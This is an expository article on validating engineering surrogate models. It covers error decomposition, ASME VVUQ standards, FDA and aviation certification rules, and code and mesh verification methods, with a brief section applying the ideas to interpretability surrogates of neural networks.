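# Validation Domains and Error Bounds for Surrogate Models, from Engineering Certification to AI Interpretability

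## Surrogate models and the errors between them and reality

A surrogate model is a fast approximation that engineers run in place of a slow simulation. The simulation, or high-fidelity model, usually solves the equations of physics over a fine mesh, and a single run can take hours or days. The surrogate approximates its results in seconds or less, so a design team can try thousands of variants or work out how much a result changes when loads and materials vary. The simulation already differs from the physical object, and the surrogate adds further error because it differs from the simulation. Before anyone relies on a surrogate to approve a wing or a car body, engineers need to know how large these differences are, in which outputs, and under which conditions.

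Car manufacturers, for example, simulate crashes with the finite-element method, which divides the car body into small pieces and calculates how each one moves and deforms. According to *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025), such a simulation takes hours to days, while a trained machine-learning model can predict the result in milliseconds to seconds.

In *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026), Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues trained several neural networks as surrogates for finite-element simulations of a car striking a rigid pole side-on at 33 km/h. They ran 200 simulations, varying the position of the pole and the thickness and shape of parts of the car body, and kept 25 for the final test. Each network starts from the positions and velocities of about 280,000 points on the structure, predicts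 their accelerations, moves every point forward by a small time step and repeats until it has covered the 70 milliseconds of the impact. This takes 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor, roughly 350 times faster than the matching finite-element run, which takes about 15 minutes. Curtosi and colleagues also give a speed-up of up to 20,000 times, but that figure compares the same 2.6 seconds with the 10 to 15 hours needed for a larger, full-scale vehicle model. At 15 minutes each, the 200 simulations took about 50 hours of computing before any training began, so the surrogate saves time overall only for a team with many designs to check.

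The best network had a relative error of 1.4% at the end of the crash. To judge that figure, we need to know what the researchers compared the network with and whether the error is as small in the output that matters to the people in the car.

### Three kinds of surrogate

*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) sorts fast models into three types by how an engineer derives them from the slower original.

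Simplified models come from expert knowledge of what can be left out. Turbulent flow has a well-known hierarchy of them. Direct numerical simulation resolves fluid motion down to the smallest eddies, large eddy simulation drops the small scales, and the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations (RANS) average the flow over time. An engineer can also coarsen the mesh, neglect nonlinear terms, or stop an iterative solver early.

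Reduced-order models keep the governing equations but restrict the solutions they may have. The engineer runs the high-fidelity model at a few selected inputs, stores the resulting states (known as snapshots), and extracts from them a small set of basis functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$. The surrogate then looks only for solutions of the form

$$u \approx a_1\phi_1 + a_2\phi_2 + \dots + a_n\phi_n,$$

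and projecting the original equations onto these functions leaves a small system for the coefficients $a_i$. A model with a million unknowns may shrink to one with a few dozen. The projection usually requires access to the inside of the simulation code.

Data-fit models need no such access because they treat the simulation as a black box. Each is a formula, such as a polynomial or a neural network, fitted to pairs of inputs and outputs from the simulation. The crash surrogates are data-fit models.

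The type of surrogate largely determines what evidence about its error is available. With a reduced-order model, an engineer can substitute the approximate solution into the full equations and measure how far it is from satisfying them, and provable error bounds start from that measurement. A data-fit model has no governing equation of its own, so most of the evidence about its error has to come from further runs of the simulation. The error of a simplified model depends largely on whether the omitted physics matters in the case at hand, which an engineer cannot determine from the simplified model alone.

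"High-fidelity" is also a relative term. Peherstorfer and colleagues define the high-fidelity model as the one with the accuracy that the current task needs. RANS requires the least computation of the three turbulence models above, but in routine aerodynamic work it is often the high-fidelity model that a surrogate replaces.

### The chain from reality to surrogate

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes how a simulation departs from the world in two steps. A mathematical model, often a set of differential equations, represents the physical system. A computer program then solves an approximate version of those equations, because derivatives become finite differences and infinite series stop after some number of terms. A surrogate adds another step. If $q$ stands for the output of interest, there are four values of it: the real one, the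 one that a perfect solution of the equations would give, the one that the simulation computes, and the one that the surrogate returns. The total error is the sum of the gaps between neighbours:

$$q_{\text{sur}} - q_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(q_{\text{sur}} - q_{\text{num}})}_{\text{surrogate error}} + \underbrace{(q_{\text{num}} - q_{\text{math}})}_{\text{numerical error}} + \underbrace{(q_{\text{math}} - q_{\text{real}})}_{\text{model error}}$$

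The equation holds exactly because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose the real peak stress in a steel bracket is 200 megapascals (MPa). An exact solution of the model's equations would give 181 MPa, perhaps because they treat a joint as stiffer than it is. The simulation, which solves them on a finite mesh, gives 180 MPa, and the surrogate gives 180.18 MPa. The surrogate differs from the simulation by only 0.1%, but the simulation is 10% too low, so the surrogate's total error is 0.18 − 1 − 19 = −19.82 MPa, or 9.9% of the real stress. Reducing the surrogate's error relative to the simulation tenfold would change its answer to 180.018 MPa, which is slightly further from the real stress.

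As this example suggests, the gaps can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. A surrogate may therefore agree with a measurement by luck, and that agreement may not hold under a different load. Whether or not the gaps cancel, the size of the total error is at most the sum of the sizes of the three gaps.

A study of a real wing section shows the same pattern. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) trained a neural network on RANS simulations of a standard symmetric airfoil for which NASA has compiled wind-tunnel data. The network takes the angle of attack and the Reynolds number (a dimensionless measure of flow speed and size relative to viscosity) and returns the coefficients of lift and drag. On simulations held out from training, its typical error in the lift coefficient was about 0.0006.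 Its errors against the wind-tunnel data were much larger. The relative error in both coefficients stayed below 20% over most of the range, with exceptions mainly near zero angle, where the lift itself is close to zero. The surrogate's error followed the simulation's error closely, and at some angles the surrogate was closer to the experiment than the simulation was. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from the simulations, so a better network would have done little to reduce it.

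Nobody can observe $q_{\text{real}}$ directly. Wind tunnel measurements have errors too, and in this experiment repeated readings at nearly the same angle gave drag coefficients up to 0.0002 apart.

The 1.4% in the crash study is therefore only a surrogate error. Curtosi and colleagues label the finite-element result "ground truth" and measure every error against it, not against a physical crash test. That is a reasonable way to rank networks, but it doesn't show how closely any of them matches a real car.

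### The basic terms

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the program solves the mathematical model correctly. The National Research Council divides it into code verification, which looks for mistakes in the implementation, and solution verification, which determines how accurately the algorithm has solved the equations in a particular problem. Validation means using measurements to check how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. The National Research Council describes this mathematically as assessing whether the real value lies within some tolerance of the prediction. The tolerance depends on the intended use, so a model can be valid for choosing between two early sketches but invalid for approving the final part.

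Calibration adjusts a model's uncertain parameters, such as the friction in a joint, until its output fits measurements. Those measurements cannot then validate the model, because it has already been fitted to them. Uncertainty quantification combines everything that might make the answer wrong, including uncertain inputs, natural variability, numerical error and model error, into a quantitative statement such as an interval or a probability distribution.

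All of this work refers to a quantity of interest, the particular output on which a decision depends. The National Research Council gives the example of a component whose maximum stress is much less certain than its average stress, so no single accuracy figure covers both. In the crash study, the quantity of interest is the occupant's survival space, which Curtosi and colleagues measure as the distance between the post behind the front door and the tunnel along the middle of the floor. Two of their weaker networks show why survival space needs its own check. MeshTransolver had a smaller average error over the whole structure than MeshGraphNet (13.6 mm against 16.2 mm), so it would be the better choice on overall accuracy. But it overestimated survival space by an average of 46 mm, which is the dangerous direction, while MeshGraphNet underestimated it by an average of 5.6 mm.

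A model's context of use is a written statement of which question the model will help answer, how, and under what conditions. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), lists questions that this statement covers, including whether the validation conditions resemble the actual ones and what happens if the result is wrong.

Some machine learning terms are easily confused with engineering terms that mean something different. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) use the example of a glacier to distinguish training from calibration. Training adjusts the weights of a network until it reproduces simulated ice velocities. Calibration then adjusts a physical input, the friction under the ice, until the trained network reproduces observed velocities. They also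 warn that cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly holds back part of the data and tests on it, is not validation in the engineering sense. If the data come from a simulation, good cross-validation scores are evidence of a small surrogate error on inputs like those in the training set, but they provide no evidence about the other two gaps.

### Estimates and bounds

An error estimate is a computed approximation of an error, and it may be too small. An error bound is a computed value that the error provably cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. The ratio of either one to the true error is its effectivity. In the bracket example, the true surrogate error is 0.18 MPa. An estimate of 0.12 MPa would have an effectivity of about 0.67 and would make the surrogate look more accurate than it is. A bound of 0.9 MPa would have an effectivity of 5, which is safe but loose. Even a perfect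 bound of this kind covers only the difference between the surrogate and the simulation, not the 19 MPa of model error.

The airfoil study shows how an uncertainty estimate can be too small. Kirsch and colleagues combined numerical, experimental and surrogate uncertainty into a band meant to represent 95% confidence, but much of the wind-tunnel data fell outside it. They had left out the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs for lack of time and resources. They estimated the surrogate's own uncertainty from 100 repeated runs, taking the difference between the largest and the average prediction at each angle. This difference measures how much the runs vary, so it stays small if every run makes the same mistake.

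The largest error in a test set is not an upper bound either. Testing twenty-five designs can show that errors of a certain size occur, but the error on a twenty-sixth may be larger.

### Average error and worst-case error

Developers tend to report average errors, which can be very small even when the error in one case is dangerous. The table shows invented errors for a surrogate that predicts the peak stress in a part under ten load cases, measured relative to its simulation. A negative error means the surrogate predicts too little stress.

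| Load case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +3 | −12 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The mean error is −0.2%, and the mean absolute error is only 2.6%. Suppose the designer accepts any part whose predicted stress is at least 10% below the permitted limit. In load case 7, the designer would accept a part with a predicted stress of 90% of the limit, although its simulated stress is 102% of the limit.

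MeshGraphNet, for example, had a mean error of 5.6 mm on the safe side but a standard deviation of 50.5 mm, against about 10 mm for the best networks. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, about one design in six would have at least 45 mm less survival space than the network predicts. *The norm, not the labels* (2026), on surrogates for stress analysis, reports a more extreme example, in which 3 of 32 load cases on the fine mesh had relative errors, measured in energy, of 4.76, 4.77 and 22.0. A prediction with an error above 1 on this scale is no better than predicting that the part does not deform at all. The median over the 32 cases would be the same even if those three errors were a thousand times larger.

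Average error is a useful measure for a team that screens hundreds of early designs and simulates the best few again in full, because an occasional bad prediction mostly wastes a little time. A safety case, however, depends on the largest error anywhere in the conditions of use. Testing alone cannot establish this, since there are always untested conditions between the tested ones. Establishing it requires either a bound that holds throughout the conditions of use or a defensible assumption about how quickly the error can change from one condition to the next.

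### Surrogates that explain neural networks

An interpretability surrogate is a simplified model of a trained neural network. Here the network is the high-fidelity model. Researchers build surrogates mainly because nobody can read a calculation spread over billions of numbers; speed matters less, since the network itself is often quick to run. Some surrogates, known as replacement models, even run in place of parts of the network. The questions in this section apply almost unchanged. A surrogate may reproduce the network's output on 99 test inputs out of 100, but if the concern is a rare harmful behaviour, the remaining input could be the one that matters. Its average error may be small even when its error is large for the particular output that somebody wants to explain. Unlike an engineer who only needs the bracket's peak stress, someone explaining a network also needs to know how it arrives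 at its answer, and two models can agree on every tested output while computing it in different ways.

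## How standards and regulators tie a model to a stated use

How accurate a model must be depends on its use, so standards bodies and regulators judge each model against a written purpose. They expect stronger evidence when more depends on the answer.

### The ASME standards

ASME formed a committee on verification and validation in 2001 and published its first guide, on solid mechanics, in 2006, according to Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), an article by two members of ASME's staff. The standards formerly carried the label "V&V". In 2021 the committee changed its name to VVUQ to draw attention to uncertainty quantification, and the documents are changing their labels gradually. The society's web page, ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, still lists V&V 40–2018, while a brochure that ASME issued in March 2026 calls the same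 standard VVUQ 40. The main documents in that brochure are these:

| Standard | Field | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| VVUQ 1 | All fields | Terminology for describing the evidence behind a model |
| VVUQ 10 | Solid mechanics | Verification, validation experiments and uncertainty for structural models |
| VVUQ 20 | Fluid flow and heat transfer | Accuracy of a simulated variable at a tested point |
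| VVUQ 30.1 | Nuclear power systems | Differences between scaled test facilities and real plants |
| VVUQ 40 | Medical devices | How much evidence a model needs for its role in a decision |
| VVUQ 50.1 | Advanced manufacturing | The life cycle of a model, from requirements to retirement |

VVUQ 10 and VVUQ 20 explain how to verify and validate a model. For example, an engineer who follows VVUQ 20 compares a simulated variable with a measurement and accounts for the uncertainty in both. Neither standard sets a point at which to stop refining the mesh or running more experiments, but VVUQ 40 provides a way to choose one.

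VVUQ 30.1 exists because engineers cannot stage a serious accident in a working reactor. They experiment in smaller facilities instead, and use scaling analysis to help judge how much behaviour there differs from behaviour in the plant.

### Two meanings of verification and validation

VVUQ 50.1 covers a model's whole life, from setting requirements through development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. During that time, people from two traditions work on the model, and they use "verification" and "validation" differently. According to ASME's summary of the guide, standards based on VVUQ 1 concern a model's quantitative accuracy, while standards based on ISO/IEC 15288, the international standard for the life cycle of engineered systems, also address the requirements of the end application.

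In systems engineering, verification checks whether a product meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. Suppose a factory orders a model of a machining process, and the specification requires predicted temperatures within 5% of measured ones and a run time under ten minutes. The supplier compares the predictions with readings from the machine. Under VVUQ 1, this is validation because it compares the model with reality. A systems engineer would call it verification because it checks a requirement in the specification, as does timing a run. To validate the model, the systems engineer would find out whether it helps the operators set the machine correctly.

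A supplier who says it has "verified" a model may therefore mean either that the code solves its equations correctly or that the model met its specification. Buyers need to ask which, because the code can solve its equations correctly and the model can still miss the 5% target.

### The VVUQ 40 procedure

According to ASME's brochure, VVUQ 40 is based on the principle that a model's credibility should be proportional to how heavily a decision relies on it and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

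ASME's technical report VVUQ 40.1 (2026) applies the procedure to a knee implant's tibial tray, the metal plate that a surgeon fixes to the top of the shin bone. Manufacturers make trays in several sizes and test them for fatigue. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Cyclic Fatigue Testing of Metal Tibial Tray Components* (2019) describes a test in which a machine repeatedly applies a force of constant amplitude to the tray. Testing every size would be slow and expensive, so the model in VVUQ 40.1 simulates a similar test to identify the worst-case size, the one most likely to fail. The ratings and numbers in the walk-through below are illustrative and do not come from ASME's report.

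The team starts with the question of interest, which states the decision or concern and need not mention a model. For the tray, it might be whether every size will pass the fatigue test.

The context of use then defines how the model and other evidence will each help answer that question. The team might write that a finite-element model will calculate the peak stress in each of eight sizes under the test load, and that they will physically test the size with the highest stress to represent all eight. This wording excludes using the model to predict how many load cycles a tray survives or what happens to it inside a patient. *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee Tibial Components*, another ASTM document, has similar limits. It covers static stress analysis, excludes the prediction of fatigue strength, and notes that loads in the body will generally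 differ from those in the procedure. It is meant to let engineers compare designs under similar conditions.

The context of use also determines which errors matter. Suppose the model gives peak stresses of 412 MPa for size 3, 405 MPa for size 4, and 350 MPa or less for every other size, and each figure could be wrong by 5% either way. The stress could then be 391 to 433 MPa for size 3 and 385 to 425 MPa for size 4, but no more than 368 MPa for any other size. Because the ranges for sizes 3 and 4 overlap, the model cannot show which is worse, but the team can test both. An error that made every stress 10% too low would not change the ranking, but it could be dangerous if somebody used the calculated stresses to decide that a tray was strong enough.

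Next the team rates the risk of relying on the model, which combines model influence with decision consequence. Influence is the weight of the model relative to the other evidence. Here the model alone determines which sizes go untested, but a physical test determines whether the chosen size is strong enough, so the team might rate influence as medium. Consequence is the harm a wrong decision could do. If the model leads the team to test the wrong size, a weaker tray could reach patients and break, and replacing it would take another operation. The team might rate this consequence as high and the overall risk as between medium and high.

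This procedure uses "risk" in an unusual sense that leaves out how likely the model is to be wrong. The team rates the risk before gathering evidence, and the rating determines how much evidence to gather.

Two companies could run identical software and need very different amounts of evidence, depending on how much their decisions rely on its results. If a manufacturer dropped the physical test and relied only on the calculated stresses, the model's influence would rise to the highest level, and the evidence that justified choosing a test size would no longer be enough. Similarly, a model that contributes to a diagnosis carries less risk when doctors also have scans and a clinical examination to go by.

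The team uses the risk rating when setting goals for thirteen credibility factors, which are separate aspects of the evidence, such as the numerical error from the mesh and the choice of physical samples for the validation tests. For each factor, the team lists activities from least to most rigorous and picks the level that suits the risk. A maturity scale grades evidence in a similar way, but VVUQ 40 ties the grade a model needs to a particular decision.

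ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from about 2014, when the subcommittee was still drafting the standard, shows what such levels look like. For sensitivity to inputs, the lowest level is to do no analysis. At the middle level, engineers vary the inputs that they expect to matter most over the values expected in the context of use. At the highest level they vary every input over its full range. The comparison between model and experiment has four levels:

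1. Engineers compare the two sets of results by eye.
2. They calculate the differences between paired results.
3. They include the uncertainty of the experiment or of the model.
4. They include the uncertainty of both, along with the error of the comparison.

A comparison by eye would be hard to defend for the tray. A team that needs to distinguish between sizes whose stresses differ by a few per cent has to know the uncertainty in each stress value, which requires at least level 3.

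The team also assesses applicability, meaning how relevant the evidence is to the context of use, because even a rigorous comparison may concern the wrong thing. Suppose the engineers glue strain gauges to a medium-sized tray and find that the model matches the readings within 3%. The gauges sit on a flat surface, but the peak stress may occur in a tight corner where no gauge fits. The engineers also tested only one size, while the model has to rank eight sizes. The team must explain why the agreement should carry over, perhaps because all eight trays have the same shape at different scales, or else test more sizes.

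Finally, the team compares the evidence with the goals, decides whether the model is credible enough for its context of use, and documents the reasoning. There is no formula for this decision. The ASME brochure describes the standard as a framework for assessments that use "sound engineering judgment", and two competent teams could rate the same model differently. Because each team has to write down its ratings and reasons, it is easier to see where they disagree.

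If the team can't meet the goals, it can redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the goals, according to ASME's drafting slides. For example, the tray team could physically test the three highest-stressed sizes and so rely less on the model's ranking. This is legitimate only if the team also changes how it uses the model, because rewriting the context of use to fit existing evidence does not by itself reduce the risk.

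### The FDA and device simulations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws heavily on VVUQ 40 in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance applies to simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence about a device, and it allows more kinds of support for those simulations than VVUQ 40 explicitly covers.

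The guidance has eight categories of credibility evidence. Three fall clearly within the scope of VVUQ 40: code verification, validation against bench tests, and estimates of numerical error and uncertainty in the simulations that support the submission. The other five include comparisons with measurements in living subjects and with clinical data from groups of patients. The FDA also counts calibration results as a category of evidence, although they cannot replace validation.

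The context of use determines which of these categories a manufacturer needs. The tray model only has to reproduce a bench test, so bench measurements are the natural comparison. If the manufacturer wanted to claim that the tray rarely breaks in patients who climb stairs every day, those measurements would not support most of the claim, because they don't show how patients load their knees.

The European Medicines Agency has a similar rule in its 2018 guideline on physiologically based pharmacokinetic models, which simulate how a drug moves through the body. How closely the simulated data must match observed data depends on the regulatory impact of the prediction.

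### Aircraft structures

Aviation law restricted structural analysis to proven uses decades before ASME wrote its standards. Part 25 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers large transport aeroplanes, defines limit loads as the highest loads expected in service. Ultimate loads are normally 1.5 times as large. The structure must carry limit loads without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate loads for at least three seconds without failure.

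A manufacturer has to show this for every critical loading condition. Section 25.307 accepts structural analysis only where experience has shown that the method is reliable for structures of that kind. Otherwise the manufacturer must run physical tests. The rule for large helicopters in the eCFR sets nearly the same condition, covering both static and fatigue analysis.

The rule therefore permits a method only for a particular type of structure. A finite-element method with a long record on aluminium wings does not automatically qualify for a composite wing with a different internal layout. But the rule sets no error limit and does not define "reliable", so somebody has to judge how similar two structures must be.

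The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains one acceptable way to make that judgement. It is not mandatory, but it draws on long experience with a requirement whose basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s. The manufacturer places each structure in one of three classes:

| Class | Relation to structures already tested | Usual evidence |
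|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design or materials, or behaviour that existing analysis does not predict adequately | Analysis, with new strength tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Similar or comparable design and materials | Analysis, with earlier tests and limited additional ones |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | Analysis, with earlier tests |

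The circular also describes where the boundaries between classes might lie. If a manufacturer makes an aircraft heavier and thickens some parts to match, but keeps the same materials and overall geometry, the earlier tests may be enough to support the revised analysis. If the manufacturer changes the rib spacing and has to rework the finite-element model extensively, the aircraft may need more tests. To place a structure in a less demanding class, the manufacturer has to justify the choice, partly by considering how far the new stresses exceed those in the tests.

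The FAA considers finite-element models of complex structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. If test results differ from the analysis, the manufacturer should find out why, even if the structure did not break. A wing that survives its ultimate load but bends in a way the model did not predict has passed the strength test. However, the result casts doubt on the model, which the manufacturer may be relying on for dozens of load cases that no one will test.

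The FAA's approach resembles VVUQ 40 in that similarity to tested structures serves the same purpose as applicability, and the amount of testing depends partly on how a failure would affect the aeroplane. The main difference is that a team using VVUQ 40 starts with a decision and works out how much evidence it needs, whereas under section 25.307 the manufacturer must test unless it can show that past experience covers the case.

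A surrogate would make this harder to show. Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to reproduce the results of a finite-element model that full-scale tests have validated. On a plain reading of section 25.307, the network is a different method of analysis. The manufacturer could use the finite-element model's record to support the network only to the extent that it could show that the two agree for the structure and loads in question.

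In *CS 25.301 Loads*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly requires manufacturers to validate their methods for calculating loads against in-flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. US law has the same requirement.

EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum for consultation, addresses the growing use of simulation in place of physical tests of large aeroplanes, which the industry calls "certification by analysis". EASA considers the name somewhat inaccurate because it suggests that testing is no longer necessary. That would be true only of a properly validated analysis used within its limits. Like final memoranda of this kind, the draft is non-binding.

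EASA sees both safety benefits and safety risks in the trend toward simulation. Engineers can simulate far more conditions than they can test, including some that are hard to reproduce on a test rig, and this may lead to safer designs. But modern simulation software is "deceivingly simple to use", and an inexperienced user can get wrong results without noticing. One precaution in the draft is to withhold the validation measurements from the analysts while they prepare the model. Otherwise, the analysts could end up calibrating the model to those measurements instead of validating it against them.

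*Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023), a research document rather than an EASA text, gives guidance specific to helicopter flight simulation. Its process also starts from the rule the manufacturer must satisfy, then sets requirements for the simulation based on judgements of influence, predictability and credibility.

### Models that learn from data

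VVUQ 40 is for physics-based models, and the FDA's 2023 guidance likewise excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. Much of the procedure would still work for them, because a team can define a question of interest and a context of use for a neural network, and rate its influence and the consequences of an error, without knowing how the network works internally.

Several of the credibility factors are written for models that solve equations on a mesh, which an engineer can refine to see how much the answer changes. A trained network has no mesh. If the tray manufacturer trained a network on 200 finite-element runs, mesh refinement would still help estimate the numerical error in those runs, but not the network's error relative to the simulation. The team would need to add a factor for this surrogate error and decide what counts as weak or strong evidence about it.

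ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but ASME's March 2026 portfolio contains no VVUQ 70 standard. In an undated conference abstract, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, the subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes that the subcommittee has recently given priority to a framework for assessing the credibility of machine-learned models. Kaizer proposes a framework of his own, which applies only to models that predict physical values. These would include the crash and airfoil surrogates.

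Kaizer objects that most existing frameworks depend heavily on experience and expert judgement. Experts write checklists from the errors they have seen, so a new type of model may fail in a way the checklist does not cover. He starts instead from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and assesses whether each can reasonably be shown to hold for the model at hand. The approach treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers know more than the current data show. If that is right, a single framework could serve both kinds of model. Someone would still have to judge what counts as a reasonable demonstration.

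The FDA has gone further with AI in drug regulation, at least on paper. In January 2025 it published a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, with a seven-step procedure that closely follows VVUQ 40. A company defines the question of interest and the context of use, then rates the model's risk based on its influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. It plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The draft sets no general accuracy threshold, so the company has to propose and justify the evidence for each use. The FDA encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early.

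## Measuring numerical error and model error at a tested condition

Once a team has decided how much evidence a model needs, it must measure the model's errors. For a physics-based simulation, this usually means choosing a condition already tested in a laboratory and working out how much of the disagreement between simulation and measurement comes from the model itself. Engineers deal with numerical error first, because a coarse mesh or a programming mistake can make a model look better or worse than it is.

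### Checking the code with a made-up solution

A program that solves differential equations replaces smooth functions with values at points a small distance $h$ apart. The resulting error, known as discretisation error, shrinks on a fine enough mesh in proportion to a power of the spacing:

$$f(h) - f_{\text{exact}} \approx C h^p$$

The exponent $p$ is the order of accuracy, which can be derived mathematically from the numerical method. With a second-order method, halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. If the error falls more slowly than that on fine meshes, the code may contain a mistake. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) recommends checking this rate as the acceptance test for a code, rather than using weaker tests such as asking an expert whether the output looks right.

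The test needs an exact solution, and none is known for most practical equations. The known solutions tend to be special cases that don't test all of the code. For example, when fluid fills the gap between two parallel plates and one plate slides past the other, the velocity changes linearly across the gap. The viscous term depends on the second derivative of velocity, so it is zero everywhere, and a code with the wrong viscosity could still pass.

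The method of manufactured solutions avoids this problem by starting with the answer. Engineers choose a function, insert it into the equations, and add whatever is left over as a source term. Take the steady form of Burgers' equation, a simple stand-in for the equations of fluid motion:

$$u\,u' - \nu u'' = 0$$

If $u = \sin x$, then $u' = \cos x$ and $u'' = -\sin x$, so the left side comes to $\sin x \cos x + \nu \sin x$. That isn't zero, so $\sin x$ does not solve the original equation. It does, however, exactly solve the modified equation

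$$u\,u' - \nu u'' = \sin x \cos x + \nu \sin x.$$

The engineer gives the code this source term and the matching boundary values, runs it on several meshes, and compares each result with $\sin x$. If a programmer has typed $2\nu$ in place of $\nu$, the code will converge to a different function, so the error will level off as the mesh gets finer and the observed order will drop towards zero.

The chosen function need not resemble a real flow. Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, notes that unrealistic functions are often better, because a realistic solution may make some terms so small that mistakes in them go unnoticed.

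Roy describes a test of two flow codes, Premo and Wind, that used sines and cosines for the density, velocity and pressure. The five meshes ranged from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129, each with half the spacing of the one before. Because the exact solution is known, the errors $e$ on any two meshes give the observed order:

$$p = \frac{\ln(e_{\text{coarse}}/e_{\text{fine}})}{\ln r}$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the two spacings. Both codes had an observed order of about 2, which matches the formal order of their numerical methods. This result verified the codes only for the options tested. Any option that changes the equations, such as a turbulence model, needs new source terms and another set of runs.

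According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a Sandia National Laboratories report, the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. The report includes blind tests to show which kinds of mistake the method can and cannot expose. It generally misses mistakes that only make the code slow or likely to crash, because they do not change the solution. The method also relies on smooth functions, and how to apply it to shock waves was still an open question when Roy wrote his review.

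### Estimating the error when nobody knows the answer

Even a correct code has some discretisation error, because it computes its answer on a finite mesh. Practical problems have no exact solution to compare against, so engineers estimate this error from how much the answer changes between meshes. They first need to make other numerical errors negligible. For example, many codes reach their answer by repeated approximation, and Freitas reports evidence that the error from stopping early should be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the discretisation error.

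The usual method is Richardson extrapolation, which Lewis Fry Richardson used in 1910 to improve his estimates of the stresses in a masonry dam, calculated by hand. Let $f_1$ be the result on a fine mesh and $f_2$ the result on a mesh with spacing $r$ times larger. If both meshes are fine enough for the power law to hold, then

$$f_1 \approx f_{\text{exact}} + C h^p, \qquad f_2 \approx f_{\text{exact}} + C (rh)^p.$$

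Subtracting one from the other gives the error on the fine mesh, and removing that error from $f_1$ gives an estimate of the exact solution:

$$C h^p \approx \frac{f_2 - f_1}{r^p - 1}, \qquad f_{\text{exact}} \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^p - 1}$$

With a third mesh, coarser again by the same ratio, engineers can calculate $p$ instead of assuming it:

$$p = \frac{\ln\big[(f_3 - f_2)/(f_2 - f_1)\big]}{\ln r}$$

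*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from the NPARC Alliance, which maintains Wind, applies these formulas to a supersonic air inlet. The quantity of interest is pressure recovery, the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that the inlet preserves.

| Mesh | Relative spacing | Pressure recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 | 0.97050 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.96854 |
| Coarse | 4 | 0.96178 |

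The result changes by 0.00676 from the coarse mesh to the medium one, and by 0.00196 from the medium mesh to the fine one. The ratio of these changes is 3.45, so $p = \ln 3.45 / \ln 2 = 1.79$, a little below the theoretical order of 2. The fine-mesh result is therefore too low by about 0.00196 / 2.45 = 0.00080, and the extrapolated value is 0.97130.

This error estimate is about as likely to be too small as too large. To be safer, Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index (GCI), which multiplies the estimate by a safety factor $F_s$ and expresses it as a fraction of the fine-mesh result:

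$$\text{GCI} = F_s\,\frac{|f_2 - f_1|}{|f_1|\,(r^p - 1)}$$

With three or more meshes, the usual factor is 1.25. According to Freitas, this value comes from several hundred flow simulations, in which the GCI was large enough about 95% of the time. With only two meshes, engineers have to assume the order of accuracy, and Roache recommends a factor of 3. For the inlet, the GCI is 0.103%, or 0.0010.

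The GCI is an error band, an interval that should contain the error with a stated confidence. It is more cautious than an estimate but weaker than a bound, because its 95% confidence comes from experience with other simulations rather than from a proof. Roy's account centres the band on the fine-mesh result, which would put the inlet's exact solution between 0.9695 and 0.9715. The NPARC tutorial applies the same band to the extrapolated value instead.

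Some researchers report only the percentage difference between the solutions on two meshes, which can be badly misleading. In Roy's example of a 5% difference, the estimated error on the finer mesh is 0.71% with a third-order method and a halved spacing, but 9.1% with a first-order method and a spacing ratio of 1.5. An engineer could make the difference as small as they liked by barely refining the mesh.

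Richardson extrapolation also requires meshes fine enough for the power law to hold. The tutorial checks this by dividing the GCI for the two coarser meshes by $r^p$ times the GCI for the two finer ones. It treats a ratio near 1 as confirmation, and the inlet's ratio is 1.002. But $p$ is calculated from the same three results, which forces the ratio to equal $f_1/f_2$, or 0.97050/0.96854. The ratio is therefore close to 1 whenever the two finest meshes give similar answers, so it barely tests whether the power law holds. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one or running another mesh is more informative. Freitas considers four meshes the minimum for demonstrating that the order is constant.

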